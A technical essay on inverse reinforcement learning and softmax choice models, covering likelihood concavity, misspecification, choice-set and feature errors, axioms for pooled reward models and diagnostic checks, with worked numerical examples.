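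Gleave and Toyer point out that the cancellation is valid for the true distribution of records but not for a finite sample, though they call it a reasonable approximation for large datasets. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) also distinguishes the two log-likelihoods. By contrast, *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2020) defines the log-likelihood as a sum over the observed records and calls it concave without any condition on the outcomes. This is true for one of the paper's test problems, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where every move has only one possible result, but it isn't true in general.

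*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the log-likelihood is concave when outcomes are deterministic and gives a counterexample for random outcomes. The following setup, which uses rewards instead of penalties, produces the counterexample's formula. At the first step, action a always leads to state y, and action b leads to state x or y with equal probability. At the second step, the chooser can accept a reward, θ_x in state x or θ_y in state y, or decline it and get zero. The observer has a single record, in which the chooser took b, landed in y and accepted.

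| θ_x | θ_y | Probability of b | Probability of accepting in y | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1 | 0.342 | 0.731 | −1.39 |
| −1 | 4.5 | 0.109 | 0.989 | −2.23 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.269 | 1.000 | −1.31 |

The parameter values in the middle row are midway between those in the other two rows, but the log-likelihood there is lower than at either. So the log-likelihood is not even quasi-concave, a weaker property than concavity which requires that a function, between any two points, never fall below the lower of its values at those points. However, raising θ_x always improves the fit in this example, so a search would not get stuck at a spurious local maximum.

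When averaged over many independent records, the terms that can destroy concavity shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records. It takes more records to make them negligible in directions where the expected log-likelihood is nearly flat, because even small terms can outweigh the curvature there.

### Concave substitutes for the likelihood

When outcomes are random, an observer can guarantee concavity for any sample by leaving out the terms that can destroy it and maximising −w·F − V₀(s₀), summed over the records. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the negative of this objective, the min-max loss, is convex. At the maximum, the expected and observed feature totals match, as in the single-choice case. The maximising weights are generally not the maximum likelihood estimate for that sample, though this objective and the log-likelihood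 agree in expectation.

Another shortcut is to keep Ziebart's path formula and multiply each path's weight by the probability of its random outcomes. The log-likelihood stays concave, because these outcome probabilities are known constants inside the log-sum-exp. But Gleave and Toyer warn that this version describes a risk-seeking chooser. Suppose a safe action has a penalty of 2, and a gamble has an even chance of a penalty of 0 or 10. Under the modified path formula, the chooser gambles with probability 0.79, because the penalty-free path outweighs the safe one even after its weight is halved. Under the recursion, which uses the gamble's expected penalty of 5, the probability is only 0.05. The shortcut is therefore unsuitable for measuring attitudes to risk, even though it is easy to optimise.

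The same model appears in dynamic discrete choice, a field of economics that grew out of work by John Rust in 1987. There, a chooser sees a fresh set of Gumbel shocks in every period and maximises expected total utility. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that this chooser has the same choice probabilities as the one in maximum-entropy IRL. Rust's nested fixed-point method tries a set of weights, solves the planning problem for them, computes the likelihood and moves to better weights. The log-likelihood it maximises has the same troublesome terms.

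Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found in 1993 that the observer does not have to solve the planning problem again for each set of weights. Their two-step approach first estimates how often the chooser takes each action in each state. By the entropy formula for log-sum-exp, the soft value of a state equals the average, over the chooser's actions, of minus the penalty to come minus the logarithm of the action's probability. If the observer uses the estimated probabilities for all later choices, the future after action a contributes

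−w·G(s,a) + h(s,a),

where G is the expected total of future features and h is the expected total of −ln p over the future choices. Both can be computed before the fit. The second step is then an ordinary additive softmax model with features f + G and a known constant h for each action. The resulting function is a pseudo-likelihood, because it uses estimated future behaviour in place of the behaviour that the weights imply, and it is concave even when outcomes are random.

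Errors from the first step carry over into the weights. The estimated frequencies may be far off in states the chooser rarely visits, and they would be nearly useless if estimated from a single record like the one in the counterexample.

Planning also makes it harder to identify the penalties. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the observer can add any function c(s) of the current state to the reward, and subtract its discounted expected value at the next state, without changing any choice probability. If some combination of the features has this form, changing the weights along it leaves the log-likelihood unchanged. They also treat the discount factor as known, because choices alone do not identify it without further assumptions. A reward equal to the logarithm of the chooser's own action probabilities reproduces all the behaviour with a soft value of zero in every state, so a chooser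 with that reward looks no further than the current step. Without restrictions on the features, the observer therefore cannot distinguish someone who plans from someone who does not.

For non-linear rewards, *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) alternates between improving the policy once and taking one gradient step on the reward, instead of solving the planning problem completely at each step. It estimates the gradient from one demonstrated and one simulated trajectory. This saves computation, but if the reward is a neural network, the problem is non-concave for the same reason as in the comparison model.

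### Does a preview time make the driving problem easier?

Jensen and colleagues argue that the preview time keeps their risk functions simple, because these apply to a future state, whereas IRL has to apply more complicated functions to the current state. They also present the convex optimisation problem as an advantage over IRL that comes from the preview time.

The paper's argument about convexity is only partly right. Its equations of motion are deterministic, so maximum-entropy IRL with the same five weights would also have a concave log-likelihood for complete records. The paper's own problem is concave only because the preview time is fixed before the weights are fitted.

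IRL also doesn't need more complicated risk functions in principle. The risk could be a bell curve around the tyre, evaluated at the car's current position, and the backward recursion would make the driver respond to it in advance. The preview model has no such recursion, so the analyst has to build the foresight into the features.

The main computational advantage is that Jensen and colleagues need only one sum over 441 actions per sample. At 60 samples a second, a 1.2-second preview covers 72 samples, and 441 controls at each would give about 10¹⁹⁰ sequences. A backward recursion avoids listing these sequences, but it still needs soft values for a continuous range of positions, speeds and headings.

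The preview model is also more robust to imperfect forecasts. The simulated car will not follow the model's simplified equations exactly. In IRL, an analyst who treats the difference as random would face the finite-sample problem, and one who ends the record after each tyre would have to assume that the driver's planning ends there too. The preview model's likelihood uses only the recorded state and the forecast for each control, so it is concave whatever the car does next.

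## What the fitted weights mean when the choice model is wrong

Concavity guarantees that an observer can find the best-fitting weights even if the operator does not choose by the softmax rule. A choice model is misspecified if it does not describe how the choices were made, and every simple model of human behaviour is to some degree. There may then be no true weights for the fitted weights to approach, so the fitted weights need a new interpretation.

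### The closest model in the family

Let q(a | s) be the probability with which the operator really takes action a in situation s. As the data grow, the average log-likelihood per choice approaches the average over situations of Σ_a q(a | s)·ln p(a | s, w), which equals

−H(q) − Σ_a q(a | s)·ln( q(a | s) / p(a | s, w) ),

averaged in the same way. The entropy H(q) does not depend on the weights. The remaining sum is the relative entropy of q with respect to p, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Maximum likelihood therefore approaches the weights whose choice probabilities are closest to the real ones in this sense, as lecture notes from Stanford derive in a few lines. The econometrician Halbert White worked out the theory in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, which appeared in *Econometrica* in 1982. White showed that the estimates still converge to a well-defined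 limit, but that this limit may differ from the quantity the analyst wants.

A second hypothetical operator dislikes a unit of risk and a unit of cost equally but pays close attention only when a choice involves risk alone. This operator faces three kinds of choice equally often.

| Choice | Better action | Really taken | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk only: one unit of risk or none | No risk | 95% | 87% |
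| Cost only: one unit of cost or none | No cost | 55% | 71% |
| Trade-off: one unit of risk or two of cost | The risk | 55% | 47% |

With unlimited data, the fitted weights are 1.90 on risk and 0.89 on cost. Their ratio is 2.13, although the operator's true ratio is 1. The fitted model therefore wrongly predicts that the operator will usually accept two units of cost to avoid one unit of risk.

The limit also depends on which choices the observer sees. If 80% of the choices are trade-offs and the rest are split evenly, the ratio approaches 1.84. If 80% are about cost only, it approaches 3.33, even though the operator behaves identically in both cases. If the softmax model were correct, the mix of situations would affect only the precision of the estimates.

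The original operator's ten choices can't reveal an error of this kind, because two weights can fit any three positive frequencies perfectly.

### Actions listed twice

Luce's axiom requires the odds between two actions to stay the same whatever else is available. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The example of the pony and the two bicycles showed how it can fail. The practical danger is that the fitted weights depend on how the observer divides behaviour into actions.

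Suppose the observer lists "continue" twice, perhaps because the machine has two buttons that do the same thing, and the operator presses each button once. The ratio of choices to slow down to choices of each version of "continue" is now 5 to 1 instead of 5 to 2. This makes continuing look less attractive, so the fitted weight on risk rises. The table shows what happens when the observer splits each action in turn into two copies and divides its choices equally between them.

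| Action listed twice | Weight on risk | Weight on cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.43 | 1.94 | 0.74 |
| Braking | 2.12 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Slowing down | 0.04 | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| Continuing | 2.12 | 2.63 | 0.81 |

The operator behaves the same way in every row. Splitting the most popular action, slowing down, distorts the fitted weights most, because each copy is then chosen less often than braking and the operator appears to have almost no preferences.

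If the observer knows which actions are copies, merging them solves the problem. Similar but distinct actions are harder. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) reports an online study of how people choose among such actions, with 77 usable participants. One group chose between a path to the left of an obstacle and an equally long path to the right, and 47.5% went left. The other group saw the same left-hand path and three similar paths on the right. The softmax model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and 41% did. The group had only 37 people, so the 95% interval around the 41% is wide, from about 25% to 57%, and just excludes the softmax prediction.

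Bobu and colleagues' LESS model divides each action's exponential by a measure of how many similar actions are available. It predicted 47.5%, well inside the interval. The similarity measure depends on the features and not on the weights, so it enters the formula as a known constant, and the log-likelihood stays concave when the penalty is additive. For the two "continue" buttons, the correction halves each one's exponential and restores the weights (1.43, 1.94).

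The LESS correction does not always make inference more stable. When Bobu and colleagues inferred preferences from the pooled demonstrations of twelve people using a robot arm, the LESS results varied more with the sampled set of alternatives than the softmax results did. LESS also requires someone to decide which features make two actions similar.

### Actions that the chooser did not have

The observer's choice set can also include actions that the chooser never considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

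An observer can even infer the opposite of the operator's true preference. Suppose the brake and the speed control have jammed, and the operator can only continue or accelerate. The operator continues every time to avoid the greater risk of accelerating. An observer who assumes the options were braking, slowing down and continuing sees the operator always choose the riskiest one, and concludes that the operator likes risk.

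Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors with paths through small grids containing lava. The simulated person picked the best path from one list, and the robot interpreted that choice using another. Regret was how much worse the robot's plan was than if it had used the person's list. When the best path was missing from the person's list, the mean regret was 2.06 if the two lists only partly overlapped and 0.23 if the robot's list contained the person's whole list. The higher figure comes from 24 cases with a standard deviation of 6.4, so a few cases with very large regret account for most of it.

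They suggest assuming a long list of available actions when in doubt, because the chosen action is then less likely to be the worst one listed. If the chooser follows the softmax rule, McFadden's sampling result supports a short list instead. An observer who omits some available actions, and discards the observations in which they were chosen, still gets consistent weights, but adding an impossible action makes the weights inconsistent. For example, if a safety lock prevents the operator from continuing but the observer lists continuing as an option, the data are separated and the fitted weights grow without limit. Recording which actions were available removes the need to guess.

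### Features that the observer left out

If a missing feature rises and falls with risk, the fitted weight on risk includes that feature's effect. Suppose each unit of risk comes with half a unit of noise, because both increase with speed, and the operator has a weight of 0.93 on risk, 1 on noise and 1.94 on cost. An observer who did not record the noise would fit a risk weight of 0.93 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.43. The fitted model would predict every probability correctly, but it would imply that the operator would give up 0.74 units of cost to avoid a unit of risk alone, when the true figure is 0.48.

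No amount of data from the noisy cab would reveal the error, because noise and risk occur together there. In a soundproof cab, where the risk remains without the noise, this operator would continue 44% of the time, but the observer would still predict 20%.

The observer may also be right to include risk in the model but measure it the wrong way. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) gives an example of two portfolios described by their possible losses. Portfolio B has the lower worst-case loss, 10 units against 13, and a slightly lower average loss if losses are interpolated between the listed points. Portfolio A has the lower loss at the 90th percentile, 9 against 9.5. An investor who worries about the 90th percentile picks A, but an observer who measures risk by the worst-case loss would infer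 that the investor likes risk. Liu, Liu and Wei also point out that different measures of risk can rank all the available options identically, in which case the observer cannot tell from the choices which measure the investor uses.

The best remedy is to vary the features independently, as Allouah and colleagues did in their mock shop. A missing feature that is unrelated to the recorded ones does less harm because it acts much like extra noise. It shrinks all the weights by a similar factor, and that factor largely cancels when one weight is divided by another.

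### One set of weights for several people

Developers who train reward models usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward to all of them. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) evaluates this practice by two standards from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires the fitted reward to rank one option above another if everyone prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the fitted ranking to match the majority's preference on every pair, whenever a linear reward can produce such a ranking. The paper proves that linear rewards fitted by maximum likelihood under the softmax model can fail both standards, and so can those fitted by minimising many other convex losses.

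The proof uses three options with features a = (2,1), b = (1,1) and c = (0,0). Suppose two thirds of people value both features equally, so they rank a above b above c. The other third want less of the first feature and ignore the second, so they have the opposite ranking. The softmax fit gives a, b and c rewards of 0.94, 0.47 and 0, which correspond to weights of 0.47 on the first feature and zero on the second.

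Suppose each option also has a near-copy, with the copy of c at (−0.01, 0.02). Everyone prefers this copy to c, because the majority gain more of the second feature than they lose of the first, and the minority prefer less of the first. The new comparisons barely change the fitted weights, so the fit gives the copy a reward about 0.004 lower than that of c, contradicting the unanimous preference.

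Under the softmax model, people choose almost at random between nearly identical options, so a unanimous choice on such a pair has little influence on the fit. The people in the example, however, rank even the closest options without error. The harm is tiny when the only choice is between c and its copy, but a system that maximises the fitted reward could change the features much more. Each step of (1, −2) in the features raises the fitted reward by about 0.4 and makes everyone worse off.

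Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) found an incorrect value in the proof by Ge and colleagues, but it can be corrected and the theorem stands (*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*). Ge and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that the softmax fit satisfies Pareto optimality when each option can have any reward. The fit therefore violates Pareto optimality only when people disagree and the possible rewards are restricted.

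Even with a more flexible reward model, the fitted reward can contradict a preference that everyone shares. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters.

Longer feature differences between options, and directions that appear more often, have more influence on the fit. If the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and all have the same length, a linear fit satisfies Pareto optimality, provided at least two people have different preferences, but it can still violate majority consistency. Real comparisons are never this even, so for a developer the result is mainly a reason to normalise lengths and balance directions as far as possible.

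Ge and colleagues designed a different rule, which fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it starts with the options that a linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, then selects the one that wins the most pairwise majority votes. The rule satisfies both standards, but they stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform existing methods.

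Nasipuri and colleagues keep the linear reward but allow each option a correction, and they choose the weights to keep both the corrections and the violations small. New options have no correction, so only the linear part is useful in practice. On real preference data with separate labels for each annotator, the linear part violated unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than an ordinary softmax fit. Another possibility is a mixture model with separate weights for each type of person, but its log-likelihood is no longer concave.

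### Preferences and biases

Better records could in principle reveal all these errors, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes one that they could not. The paper splits an agent into a reward function, which states what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. Behaviour is evidence only about the two combined, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

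An operator with weights (2, 3) who usually picks low penalties behaves exactly like one with weights (−2, −3) who usually picks the action he likes least, because changing the sign of both the weights and the temperature leaves every softmax probability unchanged. An operator who wants nothing and presses buttons out of habit could also behave the same way.

Scientists usually settle such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together, and argue that preferring simplicity doesn't help here. Reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the program's length. The habit explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour, so it is likely to be shorter than a realistic account of human wants and biases. They conclude that an observer must add assumptions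 about what counts as a mistake, and that these cannot come from behaviour.

An observer who uses the softmax model has already made such an assumption, because a positive temperature means that people tend to choose what they prefer. Few would dispute this tendency, but it is harder to say how wrong the fitted weights will be if the tendency is real and the details of the formula are wrong.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study sequences of decisions. They show that if a person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, an observer who assumes the softmax rule still infers a reward under which the same actions are best. The inferred reward is guaranteed to rank all possible courses of action correctly only if the temperature is the only error in the observer's model.

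The reassuring half of the result holds only if some reward reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. Such a reward is easy to find when it can take any value in every state, but may not exist when it is limited to a few weights on fixed features. The operator who attends mainly to risk takes the better action most often in all three kinds of choice, yet the fitted weights reverse the trade-off between risk and cost.

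A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures how far apart two rewards are by how differently they rank courses of action, and its results are much worse. Two people can behave almost identically and have nearly opposite rewards. An arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount rate or the assumed effects of actions can also produce a large error in the inferred reward.

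The first of these results can arise when operators are nearly indifferent. Weights of (0.02, 0.03) make slowing down 33.6% likely, and weights of (−0.02, −0.03) make it 33.1% likely. The two operators want opposite things, but a slight error in the choice model could cause one to be mistaken for the other. In sequential problems, parts of the reward can also cancel out over time, so even large rewards can be hard to tell apart. Neither problem arises with a few identified weights and choices that are far from random. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could help in this way, provided the restriction does not exclude the true reward.

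Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They also first show that a human who deviates only slightly from the assumed model can throw the inferred reward far off, if the deviations occur in exactly the actions the observer recorded. They consider this case too contrived to be likely. Their main theorem assumes that the log-probabilities are strongly concave in the weights, with curvature of at least c in every direction, for both the real chooser and the model. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most 2/c times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real chooser and the model.

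Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave this assumption mostly unexamined, and that the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how much they disagree. For an additive softmax model, the observer can at least compute the curvature. Suppose the original operator has true weights (1.43, 1.94) but presses a random button one time in ten. The divergence from the softmax model is 0.0007, and the smallest curvature per choice is 0.019. These values give an error bound of 0.28, and the actual error is 0.24. The fitted weights are (1.28, 1.75), both about 10% too low, and their ratio is still 0.73.

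Random lapses do little damage to the inference compared with a short planning horizon. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a person who looks only a few steps ahead and settles for a small reward nearby, unaware of a larger one further off. An observer who assumes the softmax rule concludes that the two rewards are about equally good. In these simulations, wrongly assuming the softmax rule reduced the accuracy of the inference far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did when the observer knew which kind was present.

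The softmax model is a reasonable approximation for people who usually choose what they prefer and whose mistakes don't depend on the features. It is a poor approximation for an operator who is careful about risk but careless about cost, because that operator's mistakes do depend on the features.

### Checks on a fitted model

An observer can test the fitted model by predicting choices that were not used to fit it. These should come from other people or other occasions, not from neighbouring samples of the same drive. An average score can still hide a serious error. For the operator who attends mainly to risk, the fitted model has an average log-probability of −0.56 per choice on new data, compared with −0.69 for coin-flipping and −0.52 for the true probabilities. The model achieves about four fifths of the possible improvement over coin-flipping, yet it gets the trade-off backwards. Comparing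 predicted and actual frequencies separately for each kind of choice reveals the error.

Predicting choices under changed conditions is a harder test. The observer's model would fail it in the soundproof cab. The costs that Yamin and colleagues fitted to language models also failed it when the prompt changed.

The observer can also remove an action from every list, along with all the choices of it, and refit the weights. If IIA holds, they should change only by sampling error. Jerry Hausman and McFadden turned this comparison into a formal test in 1984. The test misses some problems. With "continue" listed twice, for example, removing one copy and its single choice leaves the weights unchanged at (2.12, 2.63). The observer should therefore also merge actions that the chooser might regard as the same and check whether the weights change.

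Leaving out some situations can show even more clearly that the choice model is wrong. For the operator who attends mainly to risk, the fitted ratio is 1.0 without the risk-only choices, 1.9 without the cost-only choices and 14.7 without the trade-offs. If the softmax model were true, all three ratios would be nearly equal in large samples.

The usual standard errors also assume that the model is true, and White showed that the standard tests based on them are invalid under misspecification. Let A be minus the Hessian at the fitted weights, so that the usual covariance matrix is A⁻¹, and let g_i be the gradient of the log-probability of choice i. The robust version is

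A⁻¹ B A⁻¹, where B = Σ_i g_i·g_i′.

If the model is true, A and B are approximately equal in large samples and the two formulas agree. A large difference between them is therefore a sign of misspecification.

Robust standard errors help most when observations are repeated. If a simulator records each decision 60 times, the usual standard errors are too small by a factor of √60, or about 7.7. Summing the gradients within each decision before computing B corrects this, provided there are many separate decisions.

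Robust standard errors do not correct the weights themselves. Cosma Shalizi notes, in a review of White's book on the subject, that estimates often remain approximately normal even when the model is badly wrong, but are centred on the best approximation to the truth rather than the truth itself. For the operator who attends mainly to risk, the robust standard error of the ratio is only 2% larger than the usual one. With 30,000 choices, both give a 95% interval from about 2.09 to 2.18, far from the true ratio of 1.

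An observer who distrusts the softmax formula can instead use Charles Manski's maximum score estimator, from 1975, which looks for the weights under which the lowest-penalty action matches the largest number of observed choices. With two actions, it requires only that the better action is always more likely than the other. For the operator who attends mainly to risk, any ratio between 0 and 2 gives the most matches, and this range includes the true value. For the original operator's ten choices, any ratio between 0.5 and 1 does.

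The number of matches changes in jumps as the weights move, so it has no useful gradient. It is also not concave, so a search can stop at a local maximum below the global one. Halving the estimator's error takes about eight times as many choices, compared with four times for maximum likelihood. The estimator also doesn't measure how consistently the operator chooses.
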